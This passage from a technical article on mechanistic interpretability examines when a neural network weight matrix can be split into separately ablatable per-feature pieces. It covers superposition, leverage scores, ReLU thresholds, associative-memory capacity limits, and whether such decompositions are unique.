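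Conversely, if the features are linearly independent, there are read vectors h_i with h_i·f_i = 1 and h_i·f_j = 0 for every other j. The pieces (W f_i) h_iᵀ then satisfy (b) and (c), and their sum reproduces W on every linear combination of the features. This works for any W, even if the features overlap. For example, two features 60 degrees apart, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866), have the read vectors (1, −0.577) and (0, 1.155), so each piece outputs zero on the other's feature.

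The more the features overlap, the longer the read vectors get. For two unit feature vectors in a plane, each read vector's length is 1 divided by the sine of the angle between the features, which is about 1.15 at 60 degrees and 11.5 at 5 degrees. Long read vectors amplify anything in the activations that isn't a combination of the listed features, so the exact split can be fragile when features are nearly parallel.

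### Crowded inputs and crowded outputs

The conditions constrain only the input directions f_i, except that each output W f_i must be nonzero. The outputs can overlap, be linearly dependent or even coincide.

A matrix and its transpose can therefore behave quite differently. Put the three clock arrows side by side as the columns of a 2×3 matrix:

```
[ 1   -0.5     -0.5   ]
[ 0    0.866   -0.866 ]
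```

The matrix's input is a list of three feature amounts, one per coordinate, so the input directions are perpendicular. Each column is a piece that reads one coordinate, and the three pieces satisfy (a), (b) and (c) exactly, even though they write three directions into a plane. The transpose takes a vector in the plane and returns its dot product with each of the three arrows. Its three input directions are crowded into the plane, so it can't be split into one freely ablatable piece per feature.

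Both matrices occur in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses the features with a matrix and recovers them with its transpose. The ReLU comes after the transpose, where interference needs to be removed. A version they trained without the ReLU represented only as many features as it had dimensions. Superposition never helps in that fully linear model, so the impossible case doesn't come up. In a larger network, a matrix can still receive activations that other, nonlinear parts of the network have put into superposition.

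The embedding matrix of VPD's language model splits exactly into one piece per token (a word or word fragment the model reads), although its output directions are crowded. It assigns each of 50,277 tokens a vector with 768 entries, so it has about 65 times as many output directions as dimensions. The split is exact because each token in effect has its own input coordinate. Bushnaq and colleagues left this matrix out of their decomposition.

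A matrix may also map some of its input features to zero. If W f_k = 0, feature k needs no piece, but condition (c) still requires every other piece to give zero on f_k. If the features mapped to zero span r dimensions, W can therefore have at most n − r other features. There is no limit on how many features can share those r dimensions. In 768 dimensions, for instance, thousands of features mapped to zero could span 700 dimensions and leave room for up to 68 others. But they have to lie exactly in the null space of W, and a 3,072×768 matrix of rank 768 maps only the zero vector to zero.

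### Leverage and the least possible interference

Some features can have clean pieces even when others can't. To measure this, let S = Σ f_i f_iᵀ, the frame operator of the features. The canonical dual frame is h_i = S⁻¹ f_i, and the share that its i-th piece delivers is

```
ℓ_i = f_i·(S⁻¹ f_i)
```

Statisticians call this number a leverage score. It lies between 0 and 1, and the N scores sum to n by the trace identity.

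Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, show what leverage says about interference. Among all read vectors v with v·f_i = 1, the smallest possible sum of squared responses to the other features is

```
min  Σ (v·f_j)²  =  1/ℓ_i − 1       (sum over j ≠ i)
```

The canonical dual vector, rescaled so that v·f_i = 1, attains the minimum. The minimum is zero only when ℓ_i = 1, which means f_i lies outside the span of the other features. A fourth feature perpendicular to the plane of the clock arrows would have leverage 1 and an exact piece, while the other three would keep a leverage of 2/3.

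For the clock arrows, the minimum is 1/2, the sum of two squared responses of −1/2. For 50 evenly spread features in 10 dimensions, every leverage is 1/5 and the minimum is 4, so a typical response to another feature is about 0.29. With ten times as many features as dimensions in a 768-dimensional space, the typical response would fall to about 0.03, but there would be 7,679 such responses, and their squares would still add up to 9. Deleting a single absent feature's piece might then do little damage, but the methods allow every combination of deletions.

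Features crowded into a small subspace don't benefit from empty dimensions elsewhere. *Euclidean ∨-systems and real PK arrangements* (2026) gives a bound for tight frames. Applied to the vectors S^(−1/2) f_i, it limits the total leverage of any features that lie in a p-dimensional subspace to p. Ten features in one plane therefore have an average leverage of at most 1/5, even if the whole space has thousands of dimensions.

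### Feature dimensionality and capacity

Elhage and colleagues had a similar quantity in mind when they asked what fraction of a dimension each feature gets. In their toy model, the i-th column w_i of the weight matrix W is the feature's direction multiplied by its length. They define feature dimensionality as

```
D_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ (w_i·w_j)²        (sum over all j, including i)
```

A feature perpendicular to all the others has D_i = 1. Each clock arrow has 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, each member of an opposite pair has 1/2, and each corner of a regular pentagon has 2/5. Each value equals n/N for its shape. In models with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions, the measured dimensionalities clustered at fractions like these. Elhage and colleagues also noticed that the features' dimensionalities seemed to add up to the number of dimensions when the model packed its features efficiently.

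In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) call the same formula capacity and prove that the total never exceeds the number of dimensions. The total reaches that limit exactly when the features fall into groups in mutually perpendicular subspaces, each group forms a tight frame for its subspace, and the subspaces together span the whole space.

Dimensionality D_i and leverage ℓ_i can differ. The two features 60 degrees apart have D_i = 1/(1 + 1/4) = 4/5, but their leverage is 1 and they have an exact split. The measures differ because they assume different read vectors. Scherlis and colleagues point out that, when the features are uncorrelated, D_i is the squared correlation between a feature's true amount and the value read along w_i itself. They also propose the leverage score as an alternative capacity, and suspect, but did not check, that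 it corresponds to the best possible read vector. The minimum that Borobia and colleagues give confirms this. If the read vector's response to its own feature is 1, its total squared response to the others is at least 1/ℓ_i − 1, so the highest squared correlation is 1/(1 + 1/ℓ_i − 1) = ℓ_i. Leverage is therefore the right measure for deciding whether a linear split exists, since D_i can be below 1 even when there is an exact split.

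The frame operator of a toy model, WWᵀ = Σ w_i w_iᵀ, connects the two. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that D_i never exceeds the leverage of w_i. Since the leverages add up to the rank of W, this gives another proof of the limit on total capacity. If the total reaches the limit, every D_i must equal its leverage, which happens only if each w_i is an eigenvector of WWᵀ.

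Ivanov and colleagues then trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features, 16 to 512 hidden dimensions, and feature sparsity from 0 to 99%. The total dimensionality was close to the number of hidden dimensions throughout, deviating slightly when the features were very sparse. In these models D_i is therefore nearly the same as leverage, and one can read it as the share of a feature's signal that its own piece would deliver in the canonical split of a later matrix.

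Their results also suggest a coarser split that works. They illustrate the perpendicular groups with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. Rock, paper and scissors each have dimensionality 2/3, and heads and tails each have 1/2, for a total of 3. A matrix acting on these features can't be split into five freely ablatable pieces, but it splits exactly into two components, one that reads the plane and one that reads the axis. When the input contains only rock, removing the axis component doesn't change the output.

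Tajfar and Tajfar (2026) explain in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* that D_i needs careful handling for features that a model barely represents. A feature vector of length 0.001 that is perpendicular to all the others has D_i = 1, but at length zero D_i drops to 0. Ignoring short vectors doesn't solve the problem. When Tajfar and Tajfar checked whether the dimensionalities add up as expected in 12 trained toy models, ignoring short vectors and using a smoothed version of D_i gave opposite verdicts for two of the models.

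Nobody knows the true features of a language model, but researchers have used sparse autoencoders to fit dictionaries of directions to many models' activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions. Borobia and colleagues analyzed 40 released matrices, most of them from sparse autoencoders. The matrices had 4.5 to 85.3 times as many directions as dimensions. If those directions were the features, the average piece in a dual-frame split would deliver about 1% to 22% of its own feature's signal.

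The leverage in these dictionaries was also uneven. For a given number of directions, total interference is smallest when all the leverages are equal. Random directions came within 0.05% of this minimum, while the released matrices exceeded it by 0.55% to 20%. Autoencoders trained with the same recipe on a randomly initialized copy of one model stayed within 0.65% of the minimum, so the unevenness reflects something the model learned. In a trained model's dictionary, some directions have more of a dimension to themselves than others, and their pieces would come closer to doing their own features' jobs alone.

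## How far does a threshold after the matrix raise the limit?

If a network uses a matrix's output linearly, at most n features can have separate pieces that can be ablated in any combination. A ReLU after the matrix can raise this limit by removing a piece's unwanted responses.

### Five pieces for a matrix with two inputs

When Elhage and colleagues trained their toy model to store five equally important, rarely present features in two dimensions, the feature directions formed a regular pentagon. An idealized version of the decoder is a 5×2 matrix W whose rows are five unit vectors f_1 to f_5, 72 degrees apart. W is the sum of five pieces, one per feature. Piece i reads the input x along f_i and writes only to output neuron i. Each neuron then adds a bias of −0.309 and applies a ReLU, so neuron i fires only when f_i·x is above 0.309.

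Neighboring directions have an inner product of 0.309, and directions 144 degrees apart have an inner product of −0.809. If only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, neuron 1 receives 1, its two neighbors receive 0.309 and the other two receive −0.809. After the bias and the ReLU, neuron 1 outputs 0.691 and the rest output zero.

Ablating piece j multiplies neuron j's input by a factor between 0 and 1. For the four absent features, this can't raise the input above 0.309, so their neurons still output zero. Their pieces can therefore be ablated in any combination, and piece 1 alone gives the same output as the whole matrix. Five pieces meet all three conditions on single-feature inputs, although the matrix has only two inputs. The first step of the proof of the linear limit fails here because deleting piece 2 changes neuron 2's input from 0.309 to 0 but leaves its output at zero.

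A ReLU without a bias wouldn't be enough. Among any five directions in a plane, two are at most 72 degrees apart, so their inner product is positive and passes through the ReLU. The bias removes this positive interference, but it also subtracts 0.309 from the correct signal, so a feature with a value below 0.309 disappears. Elhage and colleagues found that their trained pentagons don't lie exactly on the unit circle, because the lengths of the weight vectors compensate for the bias.

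A threshold can separate more than five features. Fifty directions spaced evenly around the circle are 7.2 degrees apart, so neighbors have an inner product of 0.992. A threshold at 0.992 separates all fifty features, as long as only one is present and its amount is 1. The correct neuron then outputs 0.008. A later layer could multiply this by 127 to restore it to about 1, but it would magnify any noise by the same factor. The number of pieces therefore has no sharp limit when only one feature is present at a time. Adding more features to the circle shrinks the gap between signal and interference, until noise or a slightly smaller amount of the feature is enough to cause an error.

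### Two features at once

When two features are present, the pentagon decoder's behavior depends on which two they are. The table shows each neuron's input before the bias when each present feature has amount 1.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neurons that fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309 | 1.309 | −0.5 | −1.618 | −0.5 | 1 and 2 |
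| 1 and 3 | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

Features 1 and 2 are neighbors, and the decoder reads both correctly. Features 1 and 3 are 144 degrees apart. Neuron 2, which lies between them, receives 0.309 from each and fires when it shouldn't, while neurons 1 and 3 don't fire. No other decoder could do better, because f_1 + f_3 equals 0.618 f_2, the same vector the network would receive if feature 2 alone were present in amount 0.618.

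Condition (c) fails on this input because the network needs piece 2 to produce the output, even though that piece's feature is absent. The network's behavior still has a short description in terms of the five pieces, because the other four can be deleted. A parameter decomposition that found these pieces would describe the computation correctly, including the mistake.

The effect of such collisions depends on how often they happen. Elhage and colleagues obtained their regular pentagon with each feature present 5% of the time. Two or more features occur together in about 2.3% of inputs, and half of the possible pairs are neighbors. Shi and colleagues analyze two features in opposite directions along a single dimension, each present with probability p and always in amount 1. A ReLU decoder fails only when both are present, which happens with probability p². It explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 −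 p) of each feature's variance, or 99% when p is 0.01. The best linear decoder explains half, however rare the features are.

### How many features can be present together

Suppose that k features are present, each in amount 1, and that the coherence of the feature directions is μ. The neuron of an absent feature receives at most kμ. The neuron of a present feature receives at least 1 − (k − 1)μ, because the k − 1 others can each subtract up to μ. A threshold at kμ silences every absent feature and keeps every present one if

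```
1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ,     which is the same as     k < (1 + 1/μ)/2
```

The pentagon has μ = 0.809, so the right-hand side is 1.12 and the guarantee covers only one feature. With μ = 0.05 it covers ten. At ten features, the threshold is 0.5 and the correct neurons receive at least 0.55, so the margin is small. A comfortable margin requires kμ to be small compared with the signal.

The same inequality appears in sparse recovery, the problem of reconstructing a few active features from an activation vector. David Donoho and Michael Elad proved in 2003 that if a vector is a combination of k features and k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, no other combination of k or fewer features produces the same vector. They also proved that one can find this combination by choosing, from all those that produce the vector, the one whose amounts have the smallest total absolute value.

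Their result holds for features present in any amounts, but a simple threshold can fail when the amounts differ. Take μ = 0.05 and ten features again, but with one present in amount 0.5. Interference can reduce its neuron's input to 0.05, far below the threshold. Sparse recovery avoids this because it estimates all the features together, usually over many steps, whereas a matrix followed by a ReLU tests each feature separately and only once. When the condition holds, the activation vector contains enough information to recover its features, but a particular weight matrix may still fail to recover them.

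Recovery may still be possible when the coherence condition fails. Shi and colleagues point out that suitable random directions allow exact recovery when n is of order k log(N/k), which permits many more active features than that condition does. Neither result involves W, so neither is enough on its own to show that the weights split.

### How small the interference can be

For N unit vectors in n dimensions, with N greater than n, the Welch bound is

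```
μ ≥ √( (N − n) / (n(N − 1)) )
```

In 768 dimensions, 1,536 directions have a coherence of at least 0.026. As the number of directions grows, this lower bound approaches 1/√768, or 0.036. The threshold guarantee can therefore cover at most 20 simultaneous features with 1,536 directions, and at most 14 when the number of directions is very large. Real sets of directions may have a much higher coherence than the bound.

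A piece's read vector need not point along its feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives an extreme example. It starts from nearly perpendicular vectors c_i. Adding three times a fixed unit vector to each c_i gives the features, and adding three times a second unit vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, gives the read vectors. (The factor of three is one choice among many.) Any two features then have a cosine of about 0.9, and each read vector is almost perpendicular to its own feature. Yet each read vector still responds with about 1 to its own feature and close to 0 to the others, so high coherence among the features does not prove that the pieces interfere.

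But no choice of read vectors can push the interference below the Welch value. Some feature has leverage of at most n/N. If that feature's read vector has a response of 1 to it, the squared responses to the other N − 1 features sum to at least N/n − 1. At least one of those responses is therefore at least as large in magnitude as the Welch value.

Allowing somewhat more interference lets the number of directions grow exponentially with n. Garg and colleagues show this with a standard argument that uses N vectors with random entries of ±1/√n. The chance that some pair has an inner product larger than μ in absolute value is at most N² e^(−nμ²/2), so a suitable set exists for every N below e^(nμ²/4). For n = 768 and μ = 0.3, that is about 32 million directions, but the threshold guarantee then covers only two features at a time. For μ = 0.1, the formula guarantees just six directions, fewer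 than the 768 perpendicular ones. In 10,000 dimensions with μ = 0.1, it guarantees 72 billion directions, and five features can be present at a time.

These are counts of directions, and a weight matrix may not be able to have a piece for each one. In the pentagon design, each piece has its own output neuron, so a matrix with m outputs has at most m such pieces.

### Worst cases and typical cases

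Garg and colleagues set μ = ε/k, which keeps the total interference below ε for every combination of k features. This requires a width n that grows like k² log N. They also prove that no linear readout can do much better, since any that works for every combination needs a width of order at least (k²/log k) log(N/k) if N is large enough compared with k.

A bias and a ReLU don't change this rate. If a neuron fires exactly when its feature is present, its pre-activation must be larger on every input with the feature than on every input without it. The linear readout therefore already separates the two cases, and the threshold only removes the remaining interference. The proof of the lower bound first scales each read vector so that its response to its own feature is 1. If n is too small, Noga Alon's theorem on near-identity matrices shows that every large group of features contains a pair whose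 interference exceeds 1/k. By a counting argument, some feature then has 2k others that each interfere with it by more than 1/k. At least k of these interferences have the same sign, so together they can imitate the feature or nearly cancel it.

That is the worst case, and most combinations of features are less damaging. With random directions, some of the interference is positive and some is negative, so it grows like √k instead of k. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, uses this to prove a weaker requirement on the width. Without noise, and with failure probability δ, the two sufficient conditions are

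```
every combination of k features:      n ≥ (2k²/ε²) (2 ln N + ln(1/δ))
one combination, fixed in advance:    n ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2N/δ)
```

For 10 active features out of 10,000, an error below 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the first condition gives about 18,400 dimensions and the second about 1,160. Under the second condition, the readout fails on some rare combinations of active features.

Vompa compared a Gaussian estimate of the failure rate with simulations of 2 to 24 active features in 64 to 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials per setting. The two agreed closely when failures were rare. Both used random directions, whereas a trained network can arrange related features so that their interference helps. Vompa's example is "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may point in similar directions. This arrangement doesn't help with an unusual combination such as "Christmas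 in July", so reading it depends on low interference.

### When the pieces share their output dimensions

The pieces can also overlap in the output, which allows more than m of them. Take

```
W = Σ g_i f_iᵀ
```

with N random unit vectors f_i in n dimensions and N random unit vectors g_i in m dimensions, all independent. When only feature 1 is present, in amount 1, the output is

```
W f_1 = g_1 + (f_2·f_1) g_2 + … + (f_N·f_1) g_N
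```

The first term is the signal, with length 1, and the rest is noise. The inner product of two random unit vectors in n dimensions averages zero, and its square averages 1/n, so each noise term has an average squared length of 1/n. The g_i point in unrelated directions, so the average squared length of the total noise is the sum of these, (N − 1)/n, or about N/n.

Now suppose that a later layer reads the output only along g_1. It obtains

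```
g_1·(W f_1) = 1 + (f_2·f_1)(g_2·g_1) + … + (f_N·f_1)(g_N·g_1)
```

Each product has variance 1/(mn), because its two factors are independent and have variances 1/n and 1/m. The noise on this readout therefore has a variance of about N/(mn).

For m = n = 1,000 and N = 10,000, the noise vector is √10 ≈ 3.2 times as long as the signal. Its standard deviation on the single readout is only 0.1, because the noise is spread over 1,000 output dimensions and the readout picks up one of them. The readout g_j of an absent feature gets slightly more noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.11, because f_j also overlaps with f_1 and g_j overlaps with g_1.

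How many pieces W can hold therefore depends on what reads the output. A layer that uses the whole vector receives mostly noise unless N is well below n. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) also estimates the noise-to-signal ratio at about N/n and concludes that such a memory reliably holds about n pairs.

A layer that reads along each g_j and applies a threshold of 0.5 can use many more pieces than the linear limit allows. In the example, an absent feature's readout crosses the threshold about once in 400,000 times, so 10,000 readouts produce one false positive in roughly every 40 single-feature inputs. For large matrices, the chance of an error on one readout is about e^(−mn/(8N)), and there are N² pairs of inputs and readouts. To avoid errors on all of them, mn must be above about 16 N ln N. A 1,000×1,000 matrix can therefore hold several thousand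 pieces, compared with 1,000 under the linear limit and a ceiling of a million independent pieces. If k features are present, the variance is k times as large, so N has to fall by at least a factor of about k to keep the same accuracy.

### What researchers have proved about associative memories

Researchers who study transformers, the type of network behind most language models, call a matrix that stores pairs in this way a linear associative memory. For example, f_i might represent a city and g_i its country. Storing pairs as a sum of rank-one matrices goes back to the 1970s, and *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) applies the idea to transformer weights. Instead of using a fixed threshold, researchers usually test whether the correct score g_i·(W f_i) is higher than the scores of all N − 1 alternatives, much as a language model can pick the highest-scoring next token.

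*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) proves that for random directions and square matrices, the plain sum Σ g_i f_iᵀ passes this test when n² is larger than N times a power of log N. With perpendicular directions the capacity is only n, so superposition increases it greatly. The theorem requires every input to have its own output. If many inputs share one output, the capacity can fall to about n, because the pieces that write along the same g all add their interference to the same readout.

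Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, found the exact limit for the plain sum, which succeeds as n grows when n² is above 8 N ln N. The constant 8 comes from the noise. The correct score beats a given alternative by 1 on average, and this margin has variance about 2N/n², so the chance that it is negative is about e^(−n²/(4N)). There are about N² such comparisons, and all of them succeed if n²/(4N) is larger than 2 ln N.

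The best possible matrix works when n² is above 2 N ln N, and no matrix works below that. To reach this limit, Barnfield and colleagues use the plain sum on most of the coordinates, find the few pairs with a weak margin, and add an extra rank-one piece for each of them on the remaining coordinates. They also prove that when N is too large, some combination of the matrices (g_i − g_j) f_iᵀ with positive coefficients equals zero. A W that passed every test would have a positive inner product with each of those matrices, and therefore with that combination, so no such W exists. For n = 1,000, the formulas give limits of roughly 13,000 pairs for the plain sum and 47,000 for the best matrix.

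Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, studied how the best matrix gains this factor of four in N ln N. In the plain sum, the correct scores vary widely, and the lowest ones fail first. Training concentrated the correct scores just above the highest score an alternative is likely to reach. A trained matrix can therefore store all the pairs without being the plain sum of their pieces. The formulas are only approximate for matrices of realistic size. Their trained networks stored more pairs than the limiting formula predicts, and the discrepancy shrinks slowly as N grows, roughly as 1/log N.

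They also limited the rank of W. A matrix of full rank can store pairs until N ln N reaches 0.5 n². The limit falls to 0.46 n² at half the rank and 0.31 n² at a quarter. They proved that matrices of these ranks can store this many pairs, but nobody has yet proved that they can't store more. The rank of a weight matrix is therefore a poor guide to how many associations it stores. For example, a 1,000×1,000 matrix of rank 250 could hold about 30,000 associations, while its singular value decomposition has only 250 parts.

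The logarithm disappears if a later layer needs only a list of candidates. Barnfield and colleagues derive the limit for a test that guarantees the correct answer is in a given top fraction of the alternatives. For the top 10%, their formula allows about a quarter of n² pairs, or 250,000 for n = 1,000, with a vanishing share of failures. The number of weights per pair is then constant, but the list of candidates would have about 25,000 entries.

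### Storage is easier than free ablation

All these capacity results concern the intact matrix, and condition (c) asks for more. In the plain sum, the noise on a readout is small because thousands of positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Someone who can delete any combination of the absent features' pieces can remove all the negative contributions to one readout and keep the positive ones. For random directions, the remaining contributions add up to about

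```
N / (π √(mn))
```

With 10,000 pieces in a 1,000×1,000 matrix, this is about 3.2, far above a threshold of 0.5. Deleting the positive contributions to the correct readout would likewise push it below the threshold. The worst combination stays below the threshold only if N is at most about 1.6 √(mn), or 1,600 in this example. A matrix of random pieces can therefore store close to n² associations, but only about n of them can have pieces that are ablatable in any combination.

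The random ablations that Bushnaq and colleagues use in SPD would hardly reveal the problem. In this example, they reduce the standard deviation of the interference on a readout from 0.1 to about 0.06, so the output would usually still be correct. VPD's search for damaging combinations could find the failures. The two methods could therefore give different answers on whether the same 10,000 pieces are a valid decomposition. The pentagon decoder avoids this conflict because each of its pieces writes to a separate neuron, so deleting one piece can't expose another's interference.

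## Is the split unique?

The limits described so far concern whether suitable pieces exist. Even if they do, and a method finds a set of pieces that meets all its conditions, that set shows how the network works only if no quite different set meets the same conditions.

### What the weights fix

Put the write vectors of all the pieces side by side as the columns of a matrix U, and the read vectors as the columns of a matrix V. The sum Σ u_c v_cᵀ is then the matrix product U Vᵀ, and for any invertible matrix A

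```
W = U Vᵀ = (U A)(A⁻¹ Vᵀ)
```

The columns of UA are new write vectors, and the rows of A⁻¹Vᵀ are new read vectors. For the 2×2 identity matrix, taking A with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) turns the first split below into the second:

```
[ 1  0 ]     [ 0  0 ]     [ 1  -1 ]     [ 0  1 ]
[ 0  0 ]  +  [ 0  1 ]  =  [ 0   0 ]  +  [ 0  1 ]
```

If the number of pieces equals the rank r of W, then A has r² entries. Of these, r only rescale vectors within a piece (doubling u_c and halving v_c leaves the piece unchanged), so r² − r free parameters remain. For a 3,072×768 matrix of rank 768, that is 589,056. Each piece beyond the rank adds m + n − 1 free parameters. In VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues allow 3,072 rank-one components for a matrix of this size. The exact splits of the matrix into that many pieces form a family with about 9.4 million free parameters, four times the number of weights in the matrix.

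When there are r pieces, W still determines the span of the read vectors and the span of the write vectors. Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, use such a factorization to describe how one brain region influences another. Activity in the first region that is perpendicular to all the read vectors cannot affect the second, whatever the choice of A. To get a single answer, Wu and Pillow choose perpendicular write vectors, and read vectors whose readings are uncorrelated over the recorded data. This choice is a convention, and the brain need not use those particular pieces.

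Ablation removes the ambiguity when the feature directions are known and there are n independent ones. Condition (c) then fixes every piece by forcing each read vector to be perpendicular to all the other features.

A threshold, which lets a matrix have more pieces, also loosens this constraint. In the pentagon decoder, for example, piece 1 reads along f_1 and writes to neuron 1. If we raise the threshold from 0.309 to 0.4, we can replace piece 1's read vector with f_1 + δw, where w is the unit vector perpendicular to f_1, and have a spare piece read along −δw and write to neuron 1, so that the sum is still W. Piece 1's reading of feature 1 is unchanged, and its readings of the neighboring features become 0.309 ± 0.951δ. These stay below 0.4 as long as δ is between −0.096 and 0.096, so on single-feature inputs every ablation still works and the spare piece is never needed. The read vector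 can tilt by about 5 degrees either way without violating any condition.

### Learning the features from sparse activity

The feature directions are usually unknown. Dictionary learning estimates them from the activations alone, assuming that each activation vector combines at most k of N fixed directions. Several theorems give conditions under which only one set of directions fits the data, up to relabeling and rescaling. The scale is never determined, because doubling a direction's length and halving its coefficient gives the same activations.

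The main assumption, called the spark condition, is that two different combinations of at most k features never produce the same activation vector. Equivalently, any 2k of the directions are linearly independent, which in superposition requires n ≥ 2k. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) points out that almost every set of directions meets the condition when n ≥ 2k. Checking whether a given set meets it is NP-hard.

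The case k = 1 has a short proof, which Hillar and Sommer (2011) use as a warm-up in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* Suppose each feature appears alone once, and another dictionary of the same size also explains every sample with a single direction. Each f_i must then be a multiple of some direction in the second dictionary. Two features can't share a direction, because the spark condition forbids parallel features, so the two dictionaries match one to one. Three samples are therefore enough to identify the clock arrows. If two arrows can be present at once, the samples no longer identify them, because any two independent directions in the plane explain every vector in it.

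For larger k, Hillar and Sommer compare subspaces, using many samples from each possible set of k features. A rival dictionary has only finitely many sets of k directions, so with enough samples, at least k from each original set must also come from a single set in the rival. Those samples span a k-dimensional subspace, so the two sets must span the same subspace. A lemma then shows that if the subspaces match for every set of k features, the individual directions match too.

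The theorems differ in how much data they require and in their assumptions about the rival dictionary. If two of 50 features are present at a time, there are 1,225 possible pairs.

- Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, need (k + 1) samples for each set of k features, or 3,675 here. As Hillar and Sommer summarize the result, the rival dictionary must also meet the spark condition. In both explanations, every sample must use exactly k features, every possible set must occur at least k + 1 times, and the samples must satisfy some independence conditions.
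- Hillar and Sommer drop all conditions on the rival except its size and its use of at most k directions per sample. Their general construction uses k times the square of the number of sets, or about 3 million samples.
- Garfinkle and Hillar need N(k − 1) times the number of sets, plus N, which is 61,300. They also allow noise, and the error in the recovered directions is at most proportional to it.

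With 10,000 features and ten present at a time, there are about 3 × 10³³ possible sets of features, so no dataset could meet the sample conditions of any of the three theorems as stated. Those conditions are sufficient, but fewer samples may be enough.

Garfinkle and Hillar also weaken the assumptions in ways that matter for networks. Not every combination of features has to occur. Their example has six directions in five dimensions, e_1 to e_5 and e_1 + e_3 + e_5, which violate the spark condition for pairs. If the six are arranged in a circle and only neighboring pairs occur, the directions are still recoverable. The rival dictionary may also have more directions than the original. With 50 features in the same circular arrangement and enough samples, any dictionary of 60 directions that fits the data must contain at least 40 of the original directions.

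The dictionary's size must be limited, because a dictionary with one entry per sample always fits. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the equivalent failure for weights, in which a decomposition has a separate invented component for every data point. Condition (c) excludes both this decomposition and the split into expert networks.

Even a perfect dictionary determines only part of the split of W. It gives the directions f_i, and therefore the outputs W f_i, but in superposition the read vectors can still come from any dual frame.

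### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, apply the same idea to a different set of vectors. Their method, L3D, looks for directions in the space of all the weights such that moving the weights along one direction affects only a few inputs. It works as follows:

1. For each input, pick another input at random and measure how far apart the network's two outputs are.
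2. Compute the gradient of that distance with respect to the weights, holding the second output fixed. The gradient has one entry per weight and describes how a small change in each weight would change the distance.
3. Multiply the gradient by a learned matrix to get one coefficient per candidate direction, and keep only the largest coefficients in the batch, usually the top 10%.
4. Rebuild the gradients from those coefficients and a second learned matrix, whose columns are the candidate directions, and train both matrices to reduce the error.

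Chrisman and colleagues reshape each column to match the weights and call the result a subnetwork. They restrict the subnetworks to low rank to save computation.

Gradients provide many different samples, whereas W is only one. For a single matrix with input x, the gradient is the rank-one matrix g xᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to the matrix's output. If only feature i is present, the gradient's input direction is f_i. The dictionary-learning theorems apply to a fixed set of directions if each gradient is a sparse combination of them and the samples are varied enough. The theorems don't guarantee that a real network's gradients have this form. g can change from input to input, in which case one direction per feature isn't enough.

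L3D also solves a narrower problem than parameter decomposition. Its directions need not add up to W, and it is as likely to find a direction as its negative. If the directions it finds are linearly independent and W is a linear combination of them, the linear equations for known pieces determine their strengths.

Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on four toy models:

| Task | Subnetworks allowed | Result | Error in rebuilding gradients |
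|---|---|---|---|
| Store 5 features in 2 dimensions and recover them | 5, rank 1 | One per feature | 19% |
| Compute 10 linear combinations of 10 features through 5 hidden dimensions | 10, rank 1 | One per input feature | 6.4% |
| Same kind of task with 30 features in six groups of five that occur together | 8, rank 3 | One per group, and two unused | Not compared here |
| Square each of 5 inputs | 5, rank 2 | One per input | 32% |

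The first test is easier than it looks because no two circuits share a weight. The features overlap in the two hidden dimensions, but each has its own column in the first matrix and its own row in the second. Chrisman and colleagues attribute the remaining error to inputs with several features.

In the second model the circuits do share weights, because every input contributes to every output. The coefficients computed from the subnetworks still matched the true ones closely, with an r² of 0.92. This is better evidence that sparse gradients can separate overlapping circuits, although it comes from one small network with a known answer.

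The third model shows that sparsity doesn't determine a mechanism's rank. Each group should need a rank-five circuit, but rank-one subnetworks reconstructed the gradients nearly as well as rank-five ones. In the fourth model, the 10% setting allowed only half a subnetwork per input on average, which Chrisman and colleagues think explains much of the error. Moving the weights far along one direction also eventually changed the outputs for other inputs. Gradients describe the effects of small changes to the weights, but deleting a piece can be a large change.

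### A third index

A second matrix built from the same pieces can remove the ambiguity. Return to the first example of a weight matrix, W, whose two pieces write along (5, 10) and (5, −5). Suppose one also has a copy W' in which the second piece is half as strong:

```
W  = [ 7   1 ]      W' = [ 5  2.5 ]      W' W⁻¹ = [ 0.667  0.167 ]
     [ 2  11 ]           [ 4  9.5 ]               [ 0.333  0.833 ]
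```

The last matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 0.5, and eigenvectors (1, 2) and (1, −1). The eigenvectors are the two write directions, and the eigenvalues are the factors that multiply the pieces. Once the write directions are known, W determines the read vectors, so one altered copy is enough to narrow infinitely many possible splits to one.

Stacking such matrices gives a three-way array, a block of numbers with three indices. Its simplest pieces have the form a ⊗ b ⊗ c, where a is the write vector, b is the read vector and c lists the piece's strength in each copy. Each entry of a piece is the product of one entry from each vector.

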